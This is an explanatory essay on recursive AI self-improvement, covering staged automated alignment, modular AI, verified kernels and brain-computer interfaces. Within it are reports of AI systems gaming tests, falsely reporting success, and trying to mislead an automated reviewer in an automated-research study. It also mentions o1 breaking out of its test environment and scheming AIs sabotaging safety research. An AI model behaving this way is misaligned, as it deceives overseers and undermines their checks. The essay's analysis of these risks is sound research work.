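Step 2 has to show more than that the new version is harmless. If version 7 would never hurt anyone, but people can no longer tell whether its research is right, they have no reliable help with version 8. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires each assessment to cover both whether the new version is safe and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the next version.

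An early form of the plan is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in 2018. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving these to copies of the current AI and combining the answers. To judge a long contract, for example, the person might give each copy one clause. The developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new AI.

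In 2022, the researcher Jan Leike proposed that developers build an AI system just good enough to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would then use it to align more capable systems. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined how such plans could fail and concluded that people have "a real shot" at making one work.

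Bowkis and colleagues, who are more doubtful, sketch how such a programme might work. Many copies of version *n* work with human researchers on ways to align version *n* + 1. Together they estimate the chance that version *n* + 1 is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy version *n* + 1, and it joins the workforce that assesses version *n* + 2. In each round, people hand over more of the research to the AIs.

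### How errors add up

Each step in a staged plan has some chance of failing, whereas mathematical induction works for any number of steps because each step is certain. If each step of the plan preserves safety with probability 0.99, two steps preserve it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, and fifty steps with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.61. At 0.999 per step, the probability for fifty steps is about 0.95.

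Taking smaller steps helps only if checking becomes much more reliable as the gap between versions shrinks. Suppose the developers halve the gap, so that they need a hundred steps instead of fifty. If this halves the risk at each step, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through them all is 0.995<sup>100</sup>, which is still 0.61. If the risk falls to a quarter of what it was, the chance rises to 0.78. But if every check has the same 1% risk however small the gap, the chance falls to 0.37.

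These figures assume that the 1% risk at each step is independent of the others. Some of that 1% may instead be doubt about something all the steps share, such as the method of checking. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance that the method is useless and a 99% chance that it never fails. The chance of getting through fifty steps is then 0.99, the same as for one step. However, if the method is useless, all the checks fail together, and later ones can't catch what earlier ones missed. A method might also work on weak systems and fail on strong ones, so forty successes would be poor evidence that the forty-first step will succeed.

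Correcting errors between stages can greatly improve the odds. If people find and repair nine out of ten failures before the next stage begins, a 1% risk per stage becomes 0.1%, and the chance of getting through fifty stages without a lasting failure rises from 0.61 to 0.95. If they find and repair only half, the chance rises to 0.78. But an unsafe version helps to assess its own successor and may pass the failure on or hide it, so a failure that survives one stage is probably harder to find at the next. These probabilities are illustrations, although researchers have begun to measure how much safety real systems lose when they are modified repeatedly.

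### Honest researchers and wrong conclusions

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if they had no hidden aims, and that developers would then deploy a dangerous system, believing it was safe. They set aside the danger that a scheming AI could sabotage the research. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next version, since people would then know that they had failed.

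The problem starts with the kinds of task an assessment involves. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and "fuzzy" if there are no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what a bus looks like, but anyone can tell whether a photograph shows one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, despite a lack of evidence.

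One such task is deciding what a measurement shows. Developers can't safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to measure proxies, such as its answers to honesty tests or the activity inside its network, and then judge how much a good result reveals about how it would behave when it could do real harm. Researchers who want to make a system more capable have an easier job, because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve directly.

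Another is combining many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some reason to think the next version isn't scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that people initially think there's a 10% chance that it is. Each paper reports a test that a safe version always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the next version passes all ten.

- If the tests are independent, a scheming version would pass them all only once in 1,024 times. The chance that this version is scheming falls to about 1 in 9,000.
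- Suppose instead that all ten papers share an assumption about how AI systems behave. There is a 5% chance that the assumption is wrong, and if it is, a scheming version passes every test. The chance that this version is scheming is then about 1 in 180, and ten more papers with the same assumption would leave it almost unchanged.

The assessment can therefore be far too confident even if no paper contains a mistake. Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not. The links between results can also change suddenly. If a new version of the AI learned to influence its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. An AI could simplify the evidence by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

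Human research has these weaknesses too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to spot when AI does the work:

- Training rewards AI for research that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal its purpose to the model under test.
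- Copies of an AI share their weights and training data, so their errors are more alike than those of different people.
- AI can produce far more research than people can, which allows more hidden links between results.
- The case for trusting a superhuman system may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Some of these errors already occur in forms that are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests of two models from earlier in 2026. Faced with impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

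In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and the long delay did no great harm. But an overly optimistic safety assessment can lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. AI systems that do safety research therefore have to do the hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. People can't simply train them by marking their work, because the marks would contain the same errors of judgement.

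Bowkis and colleagues see two other ways to train them. Developers could use similar tasks that people can mark and hope that the skill carries over, but checking whether it had would require marking the original task. Or they could split each task into parts that are easier to judge, as in iterated amplification. Some parts would still be difficult to judge, and existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose errors are correlated.

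A careful programme could fail in this way, but the argument includes no estimate of how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on finished research projects it has not seen, where people already know the right conclusions.

Conitzer's more basic objection to handing over the research completely is that people must first align the AI that will do it, which is the last alignment work they get to do. He doubts they can do this well without a clear idea of the dangers. If recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, he thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing, but he compares relying on it to a "Hail Mary", a desperate long pass in American football.

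### What automated researchers have achieved

Carlsmith raised the difficulty of evaluating alignment research a year before Bowkis and colleagues did, and he proposed first automating the research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He is especially optimistic about automating this kind. AI could do a huge amount of it, and people could then use the results to automate the rest safely.

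*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) provides evidence on the first part of this plan. Anthropic had already used AI agents to study how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In this study, agents tried to correct ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users who are wrong, making claims that a source doesn't support, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

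For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to retrain a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. The agents repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model answered 60% of questions honestly before training and 80% afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the scores, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another scored zero.

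The researchers also tried to make cheating difficult. The agents never saw the benchmark questions and did not know about one further benchmark. A separate program did the scoring and disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's ability in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Another copy of Claude read the code for each method and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

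For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved on the original model in the benchmark that was hidden from the agents. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also appeared in almost all tests by an automated auditor, which held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

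Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen, Wen and Kirchner see this as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

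One smaller experiment resembles a single step of the inductive argument. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% on an alignment audit covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The audit did not test for any other failures.

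The researchers caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky resubmission. This is a small example of the first reason Bowkis and colleagues give, because the cheating that worked exploited a weakness in the scoring. The agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and more determined agents might cheat more successfully.

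The study supports the first part of Carlsmith's plan, at least for failures already defined and measured. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose tasks where benchmarks could show whether a method worked, so the results don't answer Bowkis and colleagues' concern about tasks that depend on human judgement. People can use a benchmark score to check whether an agent has fixed a known failure, but they have no similar way to check its report that a safety assessment has no gaps.

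The benchmarks are also only proxies for behaviour in real use, and nobody has a benchmark for a failure that first appears in the next version. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They expect progress to slow. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a system works for days, and finding those reliably could take many long runs. Alignment could then fall behind capability, and somebody would have to hold back the next version until the checks caught up.

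### Whether anyone can stop between stages

Anthropic once promised to stop training any model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company has replaced that pledge with more flexible responses. An executive said it made little sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company will do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

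Anthropic's current policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the pace of progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic doesn't need to have observed the doubling, because expecting it is enough.

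On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this judgment uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. AP (2026) reported METR's estimate that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

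Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems, assess alignment more systematically, and publish reports for outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

A company may also notice too late that it has reached a new stage. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had already occurred. Benchmark results lag behind the research that produced the models, so it makes sense for a company to also consider its expectations when deciding whether it has reached a new stage. But outsiders can't properly check that decision, because Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts private.

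In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require several well-funded laboratories in different countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It would also need verification, because a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Verification would be hard. Countries took decades to build verification systems for arms treaties, and a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A single laboratory could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who was ahead.

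Some observers doubt Anthropic's intentions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doesn't think the company's call to slow down is genuine. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement.

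Dario Amodei, one of the three people who proposed iterated amplification, is now Anthropic's chief executive. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities and argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have been little use because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. The pacing he proposed would give companies time to align their models and outside evaluators time to confirm that they had done so, without halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

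Anthropic has adopted one such limit without waiting for its competitors. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), and Amodei said the delay could grow. This gap between stages is long enough for experiments like the one with Sonnet 5, which took about 60 hours, but too short to find a problem that appears only after months of use.

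### When it pays to stop

Whether a company should stop alone depends partly on how dangerous it thinks self-improvement is. Conitzer shows this with a game for two players, who might be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and the other player nothing, but it also causes expected damage *r* to both. If both start, each faces expected damage of 2*r*.

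| What happens | A player's payoff | *r* = 1/4 | *r* = 3/4 | *r* = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2*r* | 1/2 | −1/2 | −2 |
| Only this player starts | 1 − *r* | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Only the other player starts | −*r* | −1/4 | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other player does. A self-interested player therefore starts if *r* is below 1 and holds back if it is above 1. If *r* is above 1/2, both players do worse when they both start than when they both hold back.

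At *r* = 1/4, both start and both gain. At *r* = 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. At *r* = 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player, whether or not the other has already started. Conitzer developed the game after a meeting on AI safety, and he thinks most participants there would have put *r* well above 3/2.

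The result changes if a second process adds no danger to the first. This would be the case if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. Each player then gets 1 − *r* if both start. At *r* = 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by also starting and −3/2 by holding back. If the rival has held back, the player gets −1/2 by starting and 0 by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, which makes this a Stag Hunt game.

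Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other may as well do the same, although neither would light any if they lived there alone. He suggests they might have formed the habit over years of burning candles too small to start a fire.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by breaking a pause even if the other keeps to it, so an agreement to pause needs penalties. In the Stag Hunt, a player has no reason to break the pause if it knows the other is keeping to it, so reliable verification could be enough. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably do so makes more sense in the Stag Hunt.

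Real developers may not agree on *r*. One that believes it is 1/4 will start, even if its rival is right that it is 3/2. Conitzer also treats starting as a single decision, though he notes that people could make the real decision equally clear-cut by agreeing on a red line. Under a staged plan, the decision recurs with every version, and *r* may rise as the versions become more capable. Developers who were right to go ahead at 1/4 could keep going out of habit after *r* had passed the point where even a selfish player would stop.

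## The case for building from separate modules

In a staged plan, people still have to assess one general system after another, and each is harder to assess than the last. Some researchers would instead assemble advanced AI from many modules, each with a fixed task, and let people inspect what the modules pass to each other. No single module would be a general agent able to improve itself, even if the modules together could do everything such an agent could.

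### AI as a set of services

The main statement of this view is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, driving and designing aircraft. Some of these services would develop new ones. When somebody needs a system for a new task, the development services would find out what they want, propose a design, build and test the system, and release it as fixed software.

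In this account, a development process takes the place of the self-improving machine in Good's argument. Improving AI involves many loosely connected jobs, including designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires competence at everything. As AI takes over more of these jobs, progress can speed up without obvious limit, although no single system rewrites itself. In Drexler's phrase, "stable systems build stable systems". The improvement happens in the development process, and people can examine its steps.

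Drexler points out that AI developers already separate learning from working, so an intelligent machine doesn't have to learn as it works, the way people do. The maker of a self-driving car, for example, can collect data from the whole fleet, train a new version centrally, test it and send it to every car, so the cars don't have to learn on the road. The overseer then always has a definite version to test before anyone uses it.

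Drexler relies on the boundaries between modules, because a module can't pass on information it never had, however it encodes its messages. He doesn't expect people to understand the inside of each module, but they can watch which services it calls on. A system that organises food production might reasonably use services for cooking and delivery. If it started using one for making neurotoxins, that would warn the overseer, who wouldn't need to read its internal workings. Modules can also check each other's work, with some proposing designs and others looking for faults. Drexler thinks developers can prevent collusion between them, since a module with fixed behaviour can't negotiate.

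### Separating prediction from action

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would divide the system differently, separating knowledge from action. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and the ability to act on the world. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have plenty of intelligence but no goals and almost no ability to act beyond answering questions.

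The system has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between questions.

The averaging matters when the system works as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' proposed actions. Suppose an agent wants to release an engineered microbe, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. The chance of serious harm is 2% under one theory and 40% under the other. Ordinary training might settle on either theory, but the Scientist AI would report the average, 21%. If the overseer had set a limit of 5%, the guardrail would block the release.

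Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn the Scientist AI back into an agent. A simple outside program could keep asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and carry out each answer. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, and say that laws and treaties would also be necessary. This guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. So far, researchers have tried the underlying methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for a small neural network to generate. Nobody has shown that the methods work at the scale of today's leading models.

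### Checking by parts

A system made of modules can be much easier to verify than a single large one. If three modules can each be in 1,000 states, engineers who check each module separately have 3,000 states to check instead of a billion combinations. To check modules separately, engineers give each one a contract that states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its output if the assumption holds.

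Suppose a language model reads a patient's records and recommends a drug dose. Nobody can prove anything useful about the recommendation, so the engineers put three simple modules between the model and the patient.

| Module | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter | Nothing | A dose from 0 to 10 mg (it replaces anything else with 0) |
| Timer | A dose from 0 to 10 mg | A running time of 3 seconds per mg, so at most 30 seconds |
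| Pump | A running time of at most 30 seconds | At most 0.35 mg a second, so at most 10.5 mg |

Each guarantee implies the next assumption, so the engineers can combine them into one proof. Whatever the model recommends, the patient receives at most 10.5 mg from one recommendation. The hospital can replace the model with any successor without repeating the proof, as long as the successor can reach the pump only through the limiter. If somebody raises the limit to 12 mg, the timer's assumption no longer holds, and the engineers know which step of the proof has failed.

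Modules that feed each other in a loop need more care. Suppose each of two such modules guarantees an output of at most 10 if its input is at most 10. Both could output 100 without breaking their contracts, because neither assumption would hold. To rule this out, the engineers have to prove that both outputs start at 10 or below, and that each stays there at every later moment if the other was there the moment before.

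Aircraft engineers already work this way. In Darren Cofer's overview of the Cyber Assured Systems Engineering programme, designers add a filter or monitor to a system's design, with a formal contract of assumptions and guarantees for the new part.

### A verified kernel

The seL4 microkernel is a real module with a very strong guarantee. It is the core of an operating system, with unlimited access to the hardware, and it keeps the programs running on it separate from each other. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its code does exactly what its specification describes. For each function, they stated what must be true before it runs and proved what is true afterwards.

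The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof has 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, although nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could use.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a place where the kernel's verified code violates its specification since the proof was finished in 2009. Over the same period, the project found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, such as the code that starts the machine.

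The kernel also made it possible to use unverified software. DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, describes a programme in which its test attackers could at first take over aircraft remotely. By the end, DARPA was confident enough to let them attack a Little Bird helicopter in flight with two test pilots aboard. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 in which rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation. An overseer might hope to confine a neural network in the same way, without understanding it.

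Changing a verified system can take a lot of work, which matters for AI that keeps improving. Klein and colleagues added one independent feature to a verified kernel in a day and updated the proof in under a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it disturbed some of the more than 150 conditions in the proof that the whole kernel relied on. Replacing a module therefore takes little re-verification if the new one keeps the old contract, but many important advances in AI would probably change the contracts too.

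### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

In the hospital example, the model could send a recommendation every minute. The patient might then receive 630 mg in an hour even though every module met its contract. The engineers could add a module that limits the hourly total, but they would have to think of the danger first. They would need another contract if a second pump delivered a drug that was harmful in combination with the first drug.

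The aircraft programme had a similar gap. Its verified autopilot software accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format, but according to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), this protected only against malformed messages. The specification would still have allowed a dangerous command, such as one to fly into a hillside, if it was authenticated and correctly formatted.

Drexler accepts that combinations of services might start to behave like a dangerous agent without anyone intending it. He expects developers to run into many unwanted interactions, learn which arrangements cause them, and avoid those arrangements. He also thinks this would be easier than confining a self-modifying agent that might be working against its makers. Such experience helps if early failures are mild and resemble later ones, but it is less useful against a severe failure of a new kind.

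Recent AI systems give this objection some support. The guarantees depend on knowing every connection between the modules and the outside world. Even seL4's proof that programs can't tamper with each other holds only if nobody has given them write access to each other's data. In the 2026 hacking incidents, the testers were wrong about what their models could reach. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts how an earlier OpenAI model, o1, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Boundaries enforced by separate software are more reliable than instructions to the model.

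### One model in many roles

Drexler expected a module to lack abilities far from its task. He expected theorem proving to be "reliably absent" from a vision system, and vehicle guidance from a translation system. Developers have since found it more effective to train one large model on all kinds of text and give it different instructions for each job. A model that can translate a letter can usually also write software and prove theorems.

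In a later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that systems with many components have become dominant, as he anticipated. He is right about their outward form. In a typical agent system of 2026, one model call draws up a plan, others write code, another reviews it, and ordinary software runs the tests. But the planner, programmer and reviewer are often the same broadly capable model, prompted differently for each narrow assignment.

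This weakens two of Drexler's safeguards. Withholding information from a module does little if the model learned that information in training. Checking one module with another is also less reliable if both are copies of one model and share its errors. Drexler replies that trust should come from a structure of diverse competitors, critics and monitors, and that not every component needs to be reliable. Developers can get some of that diversity by using models from different companies, but those models may have learned from much of the same text.

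It is also hard to write a contract for a general model. Klein and colleagues could specify exactly what a kernel should do, but nobody can specify exactly what it means to review code well. Contracts work better for the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that scored the agents' work in Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers. Such software can restrict a model that is neither narrow nor trustworthy.

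### Tools and agents

Even if people can build useful AI that isn't an agent, competition may push them towards agents. The dispute over tools and agents goes back to 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should work as a tool, like Google Maps. Tools and agents both calculate which action would score best, but a tool displays the result for a person to consider, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that developers could almost always choose to build the tool.

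The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools on both economics and intelligence. The economic argument is that people slow decisions down. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the pace. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

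The argument about intelligence is that an agent can do anything a tool can by answering and taking no other action. With enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should therefore perform at least as well as the best tool. It may do better, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. This argument is only about performance, so a slightly weaker tool might still be the better choice if it were much safer.

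*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool could lead to an agent without any competition. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

Drexler answers that customers want services, and that these can include agents with limited tasks. He accepts that competition will lead people to hand decisions to AI where speed is vital, as in trading or combat. But he thinks people have little reason to give up major strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is time to compare advice.

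The market has so far supported Gwern's economic argument. Leading companies build and sell agents because, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes, users want them. The evidence on intelligence is less clear, because today's agents get much of their knowledge from learning to predict text, which requires no action. Gwern also observed that GPT-3 could imitate agents even though it had learned only to predict text. Bengio and colleagues would try to prevent this by training their system to explain what people write instead of imitating it, but no such system yet exists at a scale large enough for a fair comparison.

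### When the process redesigns its own modules

In his retrospective, Drexler dismisses the idea that rapid progress requires a breakthrough in "self" improvement, asking "where is the self?" In his 2019 report, the AI that builds other systems is itself a product of the development process, so each builder helps to make the next. This is recursive self-improvement spread over many modules, and an overseer has the same problem with it as with a single system that improves itself.

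This is a loop, like the two modules that feed each other. "Stable systems build stable systems" is reassuring only if the first builder is sound and every builder passes that soundness on. Freezing each module after release makes it easier to test but doesn't show that its replacement will be safe. If Gumbau Mezquita were right that only systems that have stopped changing can have lasting safety certificates, the process that replaces the frozen modules could not have one, even though the modules themselves could.

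Drexler would let basic research run quickly with little supervision and have people concentrate on supervising the applications, because a better training algorithm does nothing until somebody uses it. However, a subtle flaw in a training algorithm could spread to every application built with it, including the modules that are supposed to check the others. Testing each application separately might miss a flaw they all share.

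Current systems support part of this objection, since AI already writes code used to develop its successors. An agent that edits its own tool definitions can also change the connections that were meant to limit it. An overseer could let a system improve its modules but not change the connections between them or the software that enforces those connections. This would rule out improvements that need new connections.

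The modular approach also does not prevent anyone from building the kind of agent it is meant to make unnecessary. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that advanced services would make a general self-modifying agent easier to build. He thinks somebody will probably build one unless others prevent it.

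## The case for merging people with machines

Building AI from modules does not make its human overseers more capable, so the systems can still surpass them. Some people would instead connect human brains to AI, hoping that the overseers would then improve along with the systems.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted such a merger for decades. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he expects people to extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud" by about 2045, which would give them millions of times the computing power they were born with. He agrees that people cannot yet comprehend so large a change, but thinks "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt".

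Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he pointed out that humans pushed other primates into small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, and said AI might do the same to humans. He wants people to achieve a "symbiosis" with AI, and thinks the main obstacle is how slowly people communicate. Fortune (2024) reports him saying that AI can communicate at terabits per second and people at only a few bits per second, so for the AI, "it's like talking to a tree".

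OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is more concerned about conflict. In *The Merge* (2017), he argues that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, people may be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. He says a merge could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. In January 2026, according to dataojitori's *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-interface company.

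People could merge with machines through implants that connect the brain to a computer, which already exist. Other methods, which do not exist today, are to enlarge the brain or gradually replace it with artificial additions, or to become an emulation, which is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain.

### Implants and the speed of thought

Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In LIFE magazine's *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance describes the operation, which took place in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. When Arbaugh intends to move a cursor, software now reads the activity there and moves the cursor for him.

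Neuralink had 21 users in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). By November it had more than 30, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). US regulators had just approved a pivotal trial, a later-stage study that could support an application to sell the device. People with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, may be eligible for the trial.

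Engineers measure such a device's communication speed in bits per second. A user who picks one of 1,024 equally likely options every second sends log<sub>2</sub>(1,024), or 10, bits per second. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a fan-run list, gives personal records for six users, ranging from 4.93 to 10.39. Able-bodied people using a mouse manage 8 to 10, according to Tesla North, so the best Neuralink users are about as fast. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk talks of reaching 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

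The brain may have little more to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people use or produce information in many activities, and found that most are about 10 bits per second. An expert typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The fingers don't seem to be the limit. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second, before making a move.

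The table compares some of their figures with the Neuralink records.

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Writing with an older implant that decodes imagined handwriting | 1.5 |
| Moving a cursor with a Neuralink implant (records) | 4.93–10.39 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The exact figure is in dispute. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the rate for step-by-step thought at tens of bits per second. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought unconscious processes such as walking might run much faster. Even a tenfold error would leave people far from Musk's million.

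Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so he could use a telephone instead. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why adding electrodes should bring diminishing returns. More electrodes let software read more brain activity, including words the person considered and rejected. The person still has to select any of it, recognise it as theirs and authorise it before it counts as something they have said, and that takes time. The Neuralink records fit this prediction but are weak evidence for it, because moving a cursor may limit the speed. Jiang also leaves open whether people have a faster inner stream of plans that nobody has measured.

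AI is already much faster by the same measure. A language model that writes 100 words a second produces about 500 bits per second, if we count characters as we did for the typist. Someone reading at 45 bits per second could read less than a tenth of that, and less than a ten-thousandth of the output of a thousand such models. Musk's terabits exaggerate the gap because they are the rate at which computers can transfer raw data. Human senses also take in raw data quickly, at about a billion bits per second.

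### Steering a faster partner

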